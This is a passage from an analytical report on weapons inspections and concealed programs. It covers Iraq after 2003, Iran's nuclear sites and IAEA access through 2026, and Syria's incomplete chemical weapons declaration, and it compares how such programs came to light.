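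After the invasion of March 2003, the Pentagon and the CIA set up the Iraq Survey Group to look for the weapons. According to the CIA, it worked from May 2003 to September 2004, led first by David Kay and then by Charles Duelfer, both former UN inspectors. Its staff interviewed Iraqi scientists and officials, visited the old nuclear sites and read captured documents. In January 2004, Kay said "we were almost all wrong" about the weapons. In its final report, the group judged that Iraq had done no work on nuclear weapons design since 1991 and that its ability to restart the program had "progressively decayed" (Los Angeles Times, 2004). Duelfer told the Senate that Iraq had also destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*.

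The mistake was understandable because Iraq had lied about its nuclear program until inspectors caught it, and about its biological weapons for four years. In 1991 it had also secretly destroyed many of its chemical and biological weapons without keeping full records, partly to hide how much it had owned. When it later said truthfully that it had none left, it could not prove this, and the gaps in its accounts looked like evidence of hidden stocks.

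Saddam also had a reason not to be fully open. He believed that chemical weapons had saved Iraq from defeat by Iran, and he said he would meet the Iranian threat by any means necessary. After his capture, he told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about showing Iran his weakness than about how Washington would react if he kept inspectors out. Coe and Vaynman's point that inspections can show an enemy where to strike applies here even though Iraq had little weaponry left to hide, because inspections could have exposed its weakness.

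Analysts were probably also too influenced by their last mistake. Vice President Dick Cheney said in August 2002 that defectors including Kamel had provided firsthand evidence that Saddam was again pursuing nuclear weapons. Kamel had died six years earlier, after telling the UN that the weapons were gone. Iraq had fooled inspectors before, and that became a reason to believe it was still doing so and to discount anyone who reported otherwise.

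IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On March 7, 2003, after 218 inspections at 141 sites, the agency's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons program. He asked for more time to finish, but the invasion began less than two weeks later.

The suspicion had some basis, since the Iraq Survey Group found that Saddam had wanted to preserve his nuclear scientists' knowledge after 1991. Duelfer also could not entirely rule out that weapons from before the 1991 war remained, though he thought this unlikely. But he told the Senate, RFE/RL reported, that there was "no evidence" that Iraq had ever restarted its nuclear program.

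## Iran's undeclared nuclear sites

Iran has hidden nuclear work, seen it exposed, negotiated an inspection agreement and twice come under air attack. IAEA inspectors worked in the country for most of that time but never had access to everything. Since June 2025 they have seen very little, and the latest reliable figure for Iran's enriched uranium is eighteen months old. Judgments about the bombing's effects therefore rely mostly on satellite images and what each government claims.

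### Weapons research before 2004

Iran joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 and says its nuclear program has always been peaceful. But in December 2015 the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* concluded that until the end of 2003 Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to building a nuclear explosive, and that some of the work continued later. According to the text in USIP's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program*, the work "did not advance beyond feasibility and scientific studies" and the acquisition of some technical skills. The agency had no credible indications of such work after 2009.

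Iran Watch's *Questions Remain in “Final” Report on Iran’s Alleged Weapons Work* criticized the assessment as incomplete. The IAEA had questioned Iran on 12 issues, including a project to fit a new spherical payload onto the Shahab-3 missile. Iran disclosed little about most of them, so the agency mainly repeated the evidence it had published in 2011. The absence of credible indications of later work does not confirm that the work ended.

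American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons program in the autumn of 2003, mainly because of international pressure after its undeclared nuclear work was exposed. The American invasion of Iraq in March 2003 may also have frightened Iranian leaders. If the agencies were right, exposure stopped the nuclear work most clearly aimed at weapons, while uranium enrichment continued openly.

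### Natanz and Fordow

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, told reporters in Washington about a secret nuclear site at Natanz, in central Iran. The group described it as a fuel factory. That December, David Albright's Institute for Science and International Security used satellite images to identify the site as an enrichment plant. The source of the group's information is still disputed, and some accounts suggest an intelligence service provided it.

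Iran said it had broken no rule by building Natanz. Its safeguards arrangements at the time required design information only 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive, and none had arrived. This was a reasonable defense of the building, but not of everything inspectors found in 2003. Iran had imported uranium from China in 1991 without reporting it, and had secretly tested centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, with nuclear material. It had also separated small amounts of plutonium at a Tehran laboratory. Iranian officials said they had acted in secret because Washington would otherwise have pressed foreign suppliers to refuse even lawful sales.

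Western governments exposed the second plant, Fordow, which Iran was building inside a mountain near the city of Qom. On September 21, 2009, Iran told the IAEA in a short letter that it was building another enrichment plant. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, France and Britain announced that their intelligence services had been watching the site for years. American officials believed Iran had sent the letter only because it had learned that they knew about the plant.

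Iran again cited the 180-day rule. But in 2003 it had accepted a stricter one, modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to report a new facility as soon as it decides to build it. Iran announced in 2007 that it was returning to the old rule, and the IAEA replied that a state cannot do that on its own.

Iran also told the agency that it chose Fordow because of threats to bomb Natanz, and that it wanted a protected plant where enrichment could continue after an attack. Few governments have said so plainly that a threat led them to build underground. Iran's account is less convincing as an explanation of why the site was first built. Iran said it gave the site to its own atomic agency in the second half of 2007, but satellite images show construction there between 2002 and 2004. Documents that Israeli agents took from a Tehran warehouse in 2018 suggest that Iran first planned the site to produce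 weapons-grade uranium. The threats may have strengthened the case for a plan Iran already had.

### What inspectors could see under the 2015 agreement

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. It would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, far below the roughly 90 percent used in weapons, and would not enrich at Fordow for 15 years. The Security Council endorsed the agreement in a resolution reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). The resolution supported the IAEA in checking that declared material stayed in civilian use and that Iran had no undeclared material or activities.

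The second job is much harder, and the agreement's most useful inspections were designed for it. Inspectors could visit Natanz daily and measure enrichment with instruments that reported continuously. They also monitored uranium from the mills onward and watched the workshops that made centrifuge parts. To supply a secret enrichment plant, Iran would also have had to hide a uranium source and a centrifuge factory. Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally too. According to the IAEA (2025), the protocol and the other monitoring cost about €10.4 million a year.

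If Iran objected to an inspection of a suspicious site, the dispute could last up to 24 days. Critics said this gave Iran time to clean up. Supporters answered, correctly, that traces of uranium are very hard to remove, but weapons research on computers or with ordinary explosives may not leave any.

After Israel published parts of the captured archive, inspectors used the Additional Protocol to take samples at undeclared sites in Iran and found traces of processed uranium. The IAEA concluded in May 2025 that several of these sites had belonged to a secret, organized program that lasted until the early 2000s. As in Iraq, inspectors needed intelligence to know where to go, but in Iran the protocol gave them the right to enter without a war.

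### What was lost after 2018

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for about a year, then began to exceed them, but it let the additional inspections continue until February 2021. In July 2020 someone blew up a centrifuge workshop at Natanz, and that November assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist associated with the earlier weapons work. Iran blamed Israel for the killing, and within days its parliament passed a law ordering the government to restrict inspections if sanctions remained. The American withdrawal and the covert attacks both contributed to that law, though it is hard to say how much each did.

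On February 23, 2021, Iran stopped applying both the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1. It also closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors. That November, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi complained that Iran was still refusing access to a workshop at Karaj, which prevented the agency from restoring its monitoring, The Jerusalem Post reported. He had already warned that the agency was becoming less confident in what it knew, according to remarks collected by the International Crisis Group.

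For more than four years before the first air strikes in 2025, Iran could make centrifuge parts without inspectors watching, so the strikes did not cause that gap in monitoring. If Iran is ever found to have equipped a secret enrichment plant, the centrifuges may well date from this period.

Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants, where Iran began making uranium enriched to 60 percent in April 2021. The EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, says there is "no credible civilian justification" for the amount Iran produced. The stockpile was not secret, however. The IAEA had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms it believed Iran held when the war began.

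### The strikes of 2025 and 2026

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's governing board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because it had not explained the undeclared material and sites. Israel attacked the next day. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Iran had recently taken steps to turn its uranium into weapons. But the IAEA had said before the war that it had "no indication" of a systematic weapons program, according to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran*. In March, the US intelligence director had told Congress that Iran was not building a weapon.

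The Israeli attacks lasted until June 24, and on June 22 American bombers struck three nuclear sites, including Fordow. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) lists seven damaged facilities that had held nuclear material, including both enrichment plants at Natanz. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and had withdrawn all its staff by the end of June.

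The bombing had ended inspections at the damaged plants, but inspectors regained some access elsewhere. In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on inspection procedures, and by November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites, Grossi told the board (IAEA, 2025). On November 20 the board passed a resolution demanding more information. Iran canceled the Cairo agreement the same day, which stopped further recovery of access to the undamaged sites.

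The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026, during a series of talks with Iran, and inspectors stopped work a second time. On June 17, Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum that left the decision about the uranium to a final deal, with dilution in Iran under IAEA supervision as one possibility. A week later Grossi said of renewed inspections, "This is going to happen", according to the South China Morning Post's *‘War of words’ won’t stop Iran nuclear inspections, says IAEA* (2026). Trump declared the memorandum dead on July 8.

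Iran then gave inspectors no access for the rest of the summer, according to the UK government (2026). In September the board referred Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The IAEA's next report, dated November 13, describes visits in September and October to the Bushehr power plant but nowhere else. The Iranian news site Tabnak published a condensed text of the report.

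| What inspectors would need to check | Latest access |
|---|---|
| Centrifuge workshops | February 2021 |
| Undeclared sites, under the Additional Protocol | February 2021 |
| Uranium at the bombed sites | June 2025 |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Never |
| Bushehr power plant | October 2026 |

### Uranium that nobody outside Iran has counted

The 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Diplomats say Iran kept much of it in tunnels at Isfahan, where satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic early in 2026. The IAEA and Western governments believed in February that most of the uranium had survived, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. They are probably right, but nobody has checked. The agency also cannot account for nearly nine tonnes of less enriched uranium,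 which would take more work to turn into bomb material.

On June 12, 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. They still do not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains uranium, according to *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026). Diplomats suspect that it is in the tunnels. Because Iran disclosed the plant, it is not clandestine in the way Natanz was in 2002, but Iran has refused repeated requests to see it.

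In its November report, the IAEA wrote that it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared material. That statement would be true whether every container lay untouched in a blocked tunnel or Iran had moved them all to a secret plant, so it is not an accusation. Iran is violating its obligation to let the agency find out which, but this does not prove that Iran is making a weapon.

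### Construction under the mountains

Iran is building a tunnel complex, which Western analysts call Pickaxe Mountain, two kilometers from Natanz. It announced the project in 2020, after the explosion in the centrifuge workshop, and said it would build a replacement workshop inside the mountains. Bermudez (2026), in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, found more construction at the site in 2026 than at any earlier time.

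The analysis, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, combined six years of satellite radar with photographs. According to OKDIARIO's *Ni las bombas ni el acuerdo con EEUU lo han frenado*, it found heavy digging until April 2024, a quieter period until January 2026, and intense activity since. Workers have reinforced the entrances and cleared away excavated rock, which suggests that they have moved on to building inside. The images cannot show whether the site contains centrifuges. Israeli intelligence has reportedly told the United States that Iran moved some there in autumn 2025, but it has published no proof.

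Trump said in late November that the United States would "absolutely hit Pickaxe Mountain" in any new attack, but that he had not seen "any real activity there" (Rai, 2026, *US could hit Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site if strikes resume*). If by "activity" he meant enrichment, his remark doesn't necessarily contradict the satellite analysts.

Albright's institute has since identified another deep site, near Behjatabad, about halfway between Pickaxe Mountain and Isfahan. Construction there became visible in December 2025. An analyst quoted by Cook (2026), in *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*, thought the tunnel entrances resembled those of Iranian missile bases but said it was too early to tell what the site was for. Iran has been burying missiles for decades, so the location alone is weak evidence of nuclear work.

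### The case for the strikes and the case against

Defenders of the strikes can point to the damage they caused. Grossi called the June 2025 attacks "devastating" and said they had considerably delayed Iran's ability to acquire a weapon. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Iranian officials say the country has stopped enriching because of the damage. Before the strikes, Iran was also a short technical step from weapons-grade uranium, and diplomacy had not made it give up its stockpile.

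*Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial in the New York newspaper The Jewish Press, argues that the attacks came partly because Iran refused to account for its uranium stockpile, and that "transparency is the surest protection against attack". The first claim gets the order of events wrong, since inspectors had verified nearly all of the stockpile before the bombing. The second is hard to reconcile with the attacks on Natanz and Fordow, which inspectors were visiting regularly until Israel attacked. The editorial is more convincing when it argues that nothing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets Iran suspend inspections until the IAEA condemns the strikes, as the head of Iran's atomic agency has demanded.

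Opponents argue that bombing destroyed the world's best source of knowledge about the program but left Iranian scientists' knowledge intact. Grossi partly agrees, since he opposes all attacks on nuclear sites and says a country with Iran's experience can rebuild. Iran argues that Washington could use inspectors' findings to pick targets, according to *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting* from the Iranian outlet ABNA24. Coe and Vaynman described this danger, and Trump's public threats make it hard to dismiss.

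But the security argument does not explain all of Iran's refusals. Inspectors have also been unable to enter the Tehran research reactor, which the strikes did not damage and whose location is well known. Yet Iran has let them into Bushehr, despite attacks close to the plant. Grossi said in September that Iran had told the agency it would not cooperate until political talks advanced, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Iran seems to be withholding access to gain leverage in talks as well as for security.

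### Set back, buried or secret

There is fairly strong evidence that the strikes set Iran back at the enrichment plants inspectors knew about. The length of the delay is much less certain, because it depends on uranium and centrifuges that nobody can count. A small plant starting with uranium already enriched to 60 percent would need little further enrichment to reach weapons grade.

Iran is also putting more of its work under mountains. The timing suggests that attacks have encouraged this, although Fordow and Pickaxe Mountain both predate the 2025 strikes. Pickaxe is more fortified than hidden, and a site built to survive bombs may never need to be secret. Iran announced Pickaxe, and anyone with satellite images can see the trucks there.

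No public evidence shows that the strikes have led to a covert weapons program. That is not very reassuring, because inspectors have no access and Iraq hid its program for ten years after the strike on Osirak. But gaps in Iraq's records in 2003 looked like signs of hidden weapons, and there were none. For now, the evidence suggests that Iran's program is damaged, but it cannot show whether Iran is using the absence of inspectors to build a bomb.

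Inspectors could answer the most urgent part of the question by counting the uranium containers at Isfahan. Grossi has proposed reviving the Cairo procedures to get inspectors there. Iran replied on November 3 that continuing American threats had removed the conditions for normal inspections, and Trump has postponed his decision on further action until January, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Delays Iran Decision to January*.

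## Syria's incomplete chemical weapons declaration

Unlike Iran, which has kept inspectors out of the places they most want to see, Syria under Bashar al-Assad let them in. In 2013 it joined a treaty with strict inspections and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction, but it left part of its weapons program off the list it gave the inspectors. The inspectors began finding gaps in the list in 2014 but did not find the hidden bombs and rockets until May 2026, more than a year after rebels overthrew Assad.

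### Joining under the threat of air strikes

On August 21, 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, an area outside Damascus, and killed an estimated 1,400 people. The United States prepared to bomb Syria. Russia, Syria's main ally, proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. Syria agreed under Russian and American pressure but denied carrying out the attack and blamed rebels, according to Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*.

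Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on September 14, 2013. The convention bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons. Each member must declare its chemical weapons and destroy them under inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Before Syria joined, its use of chemical weapons had violated the Geneva Protocol, but owning them had broken no promise.

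On September 27 the OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of member states, set special terms for Syria, and the UN Security Council backed them with a resolution the same day. Inspectors could visit the sites on Syria's list and any site that another member identified as part of the program. In principle, this gave them much of the access that inspectors in Iraq had lacked before 1991.

Assad had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention to avoid an attack. Fast, visible progress in removing the stockpile was enough to prevent one, whether or not his declaration was complete.

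### Removing the declared stock

Syria said it had chemical weapons at 26 locations, according to the Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). It also declared 27 production facilities, some of which shared a location. Most of the 1,300 tonnes it declared were ingredients for chemical weapons. Sarin doesn't keep well, so Syria stored its ingredients separately and planned to mix them shortly before use.

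Because Syria was at war, governments decided to ship the most dangerous material abroad. Ahmet Üzümcü, then head of the OPCW, recalled in *Uzumcu Berlin speech* (2024) that he and the UN each wanted to lead the operation, until Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon proposed a joint mission. More than thirty countries and the European Union contributed to a fund for the mission. Danish and Norwegian ships carried the chemicals out of the port of Latakia in the first half of 2014. An American ship, the Cape Ray, neutralized about 600 tonnes at sea that summer, and plants in Europe and the United States finished destroying the rest by January 2016.

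According to the OPCW's monthly report from May 2026, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme*, inspectors have confirmed the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities and of all the declared chemicals that left the country. Syria probably gave up most of its stock, though nobody can calculate the share without knowing the total. The removal also prevented both Assad's forces and the armed groups fighting them from using those chemicals.

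### How inspectors found the gaps

In 2014 the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team to compare Syria's declaration with other evidence, including laboratory samples. Nerve agents break down into compounds that have few other sources and can persist for years, so a swab from an empty room may show what someone once made there. Early samples from a military research center contained traces of nerve agents that Syria had not declared there. In 2020 the OPCW concluded that Syria had produced nerve agents, or loaded them into weapons, at a plant it had declared as never used for either.

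The team also checked whether Syria's quantities were plausible. Reuters reported in 2017 that Syria claimed to have used 15 tonnes of nerve agent and 70 tonnes of mustard agent in research, amounts that inspectors did not find scientifically credible. Syria also said it had converted about 2,000 chemical bomb casings into conventional weapons and then used or destroyed them, which would have left inspectors no casings to examine.

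Discrepancies like these do not prove that a government is hiding weapons, as the false alarm over Iraq showed. But by October 2024 Syria had amended its declaration 20 times, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights monitoring group, and the amendments acknowledged parts of the program it had not disclosed before. That many amendments in eleven years are hard to explain as bad record-keeping, though an honest government fighting a civil war might need to make a few corrections.

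The team recorded 26 issues with the declaration. Seven are now resolved. According to the OPCW, the other 19 involve large quantities of "potentially undeclared and/or unverified" agents and munitions.

### Attacks after the stockpile had gone

The strongest evidence against the declaration came from sarin victims. In April 2020 OPCW investigators blamed the Syrian air force for two sarin attacks in March 2017 on Ltamenah, a town in the north. Syria's declared stockpile no longer existed when the attacks took place. al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) concluded that Syria had either left some sarin out of its declaration or started making it again. Either would have broken the convention, but the 2013 declaration would have been false about sarin only if Syria had left some out.

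A sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun followed in April 2017, and a chlorine attack on Douma, near Damascus, in April 2018. The United States responded to both with air strikes (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). Chlorine attacks reveal much less about a hidden stockpile than sarin attacks do, because any country that treats drinking water needs chlorine, and Syria could lawfully own it until it put the gas in a weapon.

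By January 2026 the OPCW's investigators had issued five reports identifying who was responsible for seven chemical attacks, according to Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy*. They found that government forces had used sarin and chlorine, and that the Islamic State group had used mustard agent.

In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah, declare any chemical weapons it still had, and settle the open issues. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the member states suspended its voting rights, which they had never done to any country. Syria lost some standing but gave up nothing more. The threat of losing its vote was far weaker than the threat of air strikes, which had produced a declaration within weeks in 2013.

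### The Syrian and Russian denials

Assad's government denied ever using chemical weapons. Russia still questions the findings, though it praises the new Syrian government for cooperating. In June 2026 Russia's delegate told the Security Council that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself", according to UN News' *Syria*. *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), the UN transcript of a September meeting, records his argument that the organization had dragged the matter out for ten years to pressure Damascus. He also said that armed groups had repeatedly held large parts of Syria and that Islamic State had the skills to make chemical weapons.

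He is right about Islamic State, as OPCW investigators found. But the munitions inspectors discovered in 2026 include aerial bombs, and the rebels had no air force.

A better reason for caution is that the new government has an interest in blaming Assad, and inspectors depend on it for access and documents. This objection is weaker because the inspectors had earlier reason to look where they did. In January, four months before the discovery, they and the government discussed visits to several high-priority locations near Latakia, according to the UN's *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Suspicions about the declaration also go back to 2014, long before Syria's present leaders took power.

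### What inspectors have found since December 2024

After Assad fled in December 2024, the new authorities promised to open the program to inspection, and OPCW teams began visiting in March 2025. Besides the 26 declared locations, the organization has information about more than 100 others that may have been involved. The Media Line's *Inspectors Warn*, citing New York Times reporting, attributes that figure to intelligence services and nonprofit researchers. These locations are therefore only leads, and some may turn out to be ordinary military buildings. By late May 2026, inspectors had visited more than 20 locations and thought at least four might belong in Syria's declaration.

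The inspectors' early finds were small. In August 2025 they sampled decaying, buried barrels and found a chemical warfare agent and one of its breakdown products. New samples in January 2026 contained a second agent. At a site near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after Syria reported them to the OPCW, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. The public reports do not identify the cylinders' contents.

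The US-Israeli war with Iran forced the inspectors to leave Syria in March. They returned in the spring, and in May they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites in the northern coastal and central areas, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, said there were more than 70 munitions and that the chemicals included sarin ingredients and hexamine, an industrial chemical that Syria's weapons makers added to sarin.

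Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, told the Security Council that some of the bombs were the type used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta. This fits the OPCW's earlier conclusions about who carried out those attacks. It also shows that Assad's government left working parts of its arsenal out of its declaration, which discrepancies in the paperwork could only suggest.

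In June the new government amended the declaration again, adding a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions, and two storage sites for what the inspectors had found. In August inspectors watched the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed under verification in Syria since 2014. The bombs were empty, so destroying them did not reduce any hidden supply of sarin. In early November inspectors found more equipment probably connected with making or using chemical weapons, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026) reports that on November 26 the state news agency announced the destruction of a first chemical missile.

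Nobody has publicly established how much nerve agent Assad's government kept or made after 2013, whether any is left, or where the sarin used in 2017 came from. Foreign Minister Asaad al-Shaibani says that land mines and damaged buildings are slowing the search and that the old government hid or destroyed records, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*.

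Israel may have destroyed evidence of what Syria left out of its declaration. It bombed suspected chemical weapons sites soon after Assad fell, and its foreign minister, Gideon Saar, said the aim was to keep the weapons from "the hands of radicals". That fear was reasonable because Syria's army had just collapsed, but airstrikes can burn documents and scatter the equipment that would show how a site worked. Syria says Israeli attacks have also delayed inspections, though Defence24 notes that nobody has independently confirmed by how much.

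### Why a complete list is so hard to verify

Checking that declared items are real is fairly simple. Inspectors have a list and addresses, and they can count the bombs, sample the drums and watch a crew cut up the equipment. In August 2026 they confirmed that the stored items matched Syria's new declarations. But such a match doesn't show whether there are more weapons in a warehouse that isn't on the list. A decade earlier, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of Syria's declared chemicals while the undeclared bombs stayed hidden.

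To check that a list is complete, inspectors have to rule out weapons everywhere else. One hidden bomb proves the list wrong, but no number of empty buildings proves it right. Suppose that 5 of 100 suspected sites contain weapons, and that inspectors visit 20 of the 100 at random. The chance that they miss all five is about 32 percent:

(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.32

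Real inspectors do better than this because they go to the most suspicious places first. But the calculation assumes that every hidden weapon is at a site somebody already suspects, and that inspectors always find it when they visit the right site. The same problem would arise with a government's declaration of its AI chips.

Inspectors can also check a declaration by working out how much material the program must have had. If a country imported enough chemicals for 100 tonnes of an agent and can account for only 80, it should be able to explain the other 20. This method exposed many of the problems with Syria's declaration without anyone finding a hidden site. But it depends on records. If a government claims that the missing material went into experiments or that the files burned in the war, inspectors don't know where to look, even though they know something is wrong.

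Under Assad, inspectors had the legal right to go to suspicious sites but lacked the cooperation they needed to learn which sites mattered. The new government has handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents and let inspectors interview people who worked in the program. Even so, Katoub told Arms Control Today that he doesn't "believe that we'll be able to have a 100-percent accurate declaration".

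OPCW members seem to have accepted this. In 2021 they decided that Syria would regain its rights only after meeting all the demands of July 2020, including settling every open issue. In November 2025 they let the Executive Council restore the rights earlier, taking into account "any progress made". The council did so by consensus in July 2026, with 19 issues still unresolved.

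## What the programs had in common and where they differed

All five governments mixed genuine compliance with cheating, so foreign governments that wanted to believe they were complying could always find real evidence for it. Germany gave up millions of rifles. Iraq kept its declared uranium where it said it was, Iran let inspectors into Natanz after an exile group had named the site, and some staff at the Soviet Union's Biopreparat did make medicines. Inspectors in Syria confirmed the destruction of real weapons while others remained hidden.

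| | Soviet Union | Germany | Iraq | Iran | Syria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits chosen or imposed | Chosen | Imposed | Chosen | Chosen | Chosen under threat of air strikes |
| Inspection rights | None | Anywhere in Germany until 1927, none abroad | Declared nuclear material only, until 1991 | Declared material only until 2003, wider at times since | Declared sites and any site another member named |
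| Main motive | Ambitions of scientists and officers | Military recovery | Deterring Israel and Iran | Disputed, probably the option of a bomb | Probably a reserve of usable weapons |
| Scale | Up to about 65,000 staff | More than 420 pilots and ground crew trained at Lipetsk | More than 20 sites | Two secret enrichment plants, besides weapons research | More than 70 munitions found so far |
| Years from start to firm exposure | 18 (1971–1989) | 4 (1922–1926) | 10 (1981–1991) | 11 (1991–2002) | 13 (2013–2026) |
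| What exposed it | A defector | A business partner's leak | Inspectors after a lost war | An exile group | Inspectors after a change of regime |
| What happened next | Private protests, an admission in 1992, military institutes never opened | Inspectors left and the secret work grew | Inspectors dismantled the program | Weapons work apparently halted, a deal in 2015, air strikes from 2025 | Destruction of the hidden munitions began in 2026 |

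The starting years are debatable. The Soviet count begins with the expansion that Moscow approved in 1971, although the country had worked on biological weapons since 1928. Germany's begins with its army's talks with the Red Army, and Syria's with its false declaration. Iran's begins with a secret uranium import, but counting from its first purchase of centrifuge designs in 1987 would make it 15 years. Using the table's dates, the median is 11 years. For comparison, the United States discovered the nuclear complex at Dimona in Israel, a friendly country, in late 1960. According to the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*, that was more than five years after Israel secretly decided to start a nuclear program, but less than that after construction began.

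Inspectors with wide access suspected cheating earlier, but proof usually came from other sources. Allied officers in Germany and chemical weapons inspectors in Syria found signs of cheating early, while the IAEA, which could inspect only the material Iraq had declared, noticed nothing. A businessman with a grievance revealed the Soviet side of German rearmament, and Syria's hidden bombs were found only after the government fell.

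The programs' motives differed more than their methods. Iraq wanted to deter two enemies, while the Soviet program arose at least as much from biologists seeking funding as from a wish to deter anyone. Whom a government had to deceive also depended on whether it had chosen its limits. Many Germans despised the Treaty of Versailles, which had been imposed on their country, and helped hide weapons from the inspectors. The Soviet Union had helped write the treaty it was breaking, and its program managers kept the secret from most of their own government.

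### How the programs came to light

Insiders were usually the best source because they could explain what a building was for. Pasechnik did this for Biopreparat, and Iraq admitted a good deal merely because it feared what Hussein Kamel would say. But insiders come forward when it suits them, and some lie. The United States went to war in 2003 partly because of claims by an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had invented a fleet of mobile germ laboratories.

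Taiwan's nuclear program is the clearest case of an insider stopping a program. Taiwan became interested in nuclear weapons after China's first test in 1964, and it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970. The United States made it give up work on extracting plutonium in the 1970s, but some of the work resumed in secret. Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of the institute doing the work, was reporting to the CIA, which brought him to the United States in January 1988. American officials used his information to press Taiwan's new president, Lee Teng-hui, and Taiwan soon shut down the reactor that could have supplied the plutonium. Because Chang was already an American agent, Washington could prepare its demands before Taiwan knew he was gone, whereas the defection of the Soviet bioweapons scientist Vladimir Pasechnik had surprised the British.

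The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk is the only accident among the five cases. Western governments learned from it where to look, but Soviet officials continued to blame contaminated meat for more than a decade. An accident like this is also possible only with a weapon that can harm people outside the facility.

Inspectors learned most after a war or a change of regime, when they could read the files and question the staff, but no government can plan on that. Before the 1991 war, governments generally assumed that a secret program would divert material from inspected sites, and they relied on national intelligence to find anything separate from those sites, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Proliferation Case Studies*. Iraq's program was mostly separate, and intelligence agencies missed most of it.

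Satellites were most useful for checking a tip, as at Natanz. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, say the main problem in finding undeclared stocks is knowing where to look, though purpose-built weapons bunkers are easy to recognize from above. Photographs also reveal little about intentions. American estimates of which countries wanted nuclear weapons improved sharply around 1960, just after the first Corona spy satellites flew, but the *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* gives good reasons to doubt that Corona was responsible. The satellites mostly photographed countries other than those for which the estimates had improved. Analysts had assessed only two of Corona's targets both before and after it flew, and their estimates got better for China and worse for Israel.

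A photograph can be enough to show a violation when a treaty restricts where a structure can be built. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missile defenses, allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of each country's territory, facing outward, because a radar deep inside the country could help direct a nationwide defense. In 1983 American analysts saw a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, about 750 kilometers from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said it was for tracking spacecraft, which the treaty permitted, but its position and direction suited early warning much better.

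Soviet officials could not move or hide the radar. Gorbachev let members of the US Congress visit it in 1987 and stopped construction that year. In 1989 his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty, and the Soviet Union later dismantled it. In 1990 Gorbachev was still denying the biological weapons program to the same Western governments, which had a defector's account of the program but no photograph that could prove it existed.

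Libya's nuclear program is a clearer example of discovery through suppliers than any of the five main cases. Libya had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and later bought centrifuge equipment from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan. British and American intelligence had penetrated the network, and in October 2003 they had a German-owned ship diverted to Italy, where officials found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. That December the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, announced that he was giving up the program. His officials had been in secret talks with Britain and the United States since March, so the seizure cannot have been the only reason. The invasion of Iraq and the hope of ending sanctions probably contributed, but it is hard to say how much.

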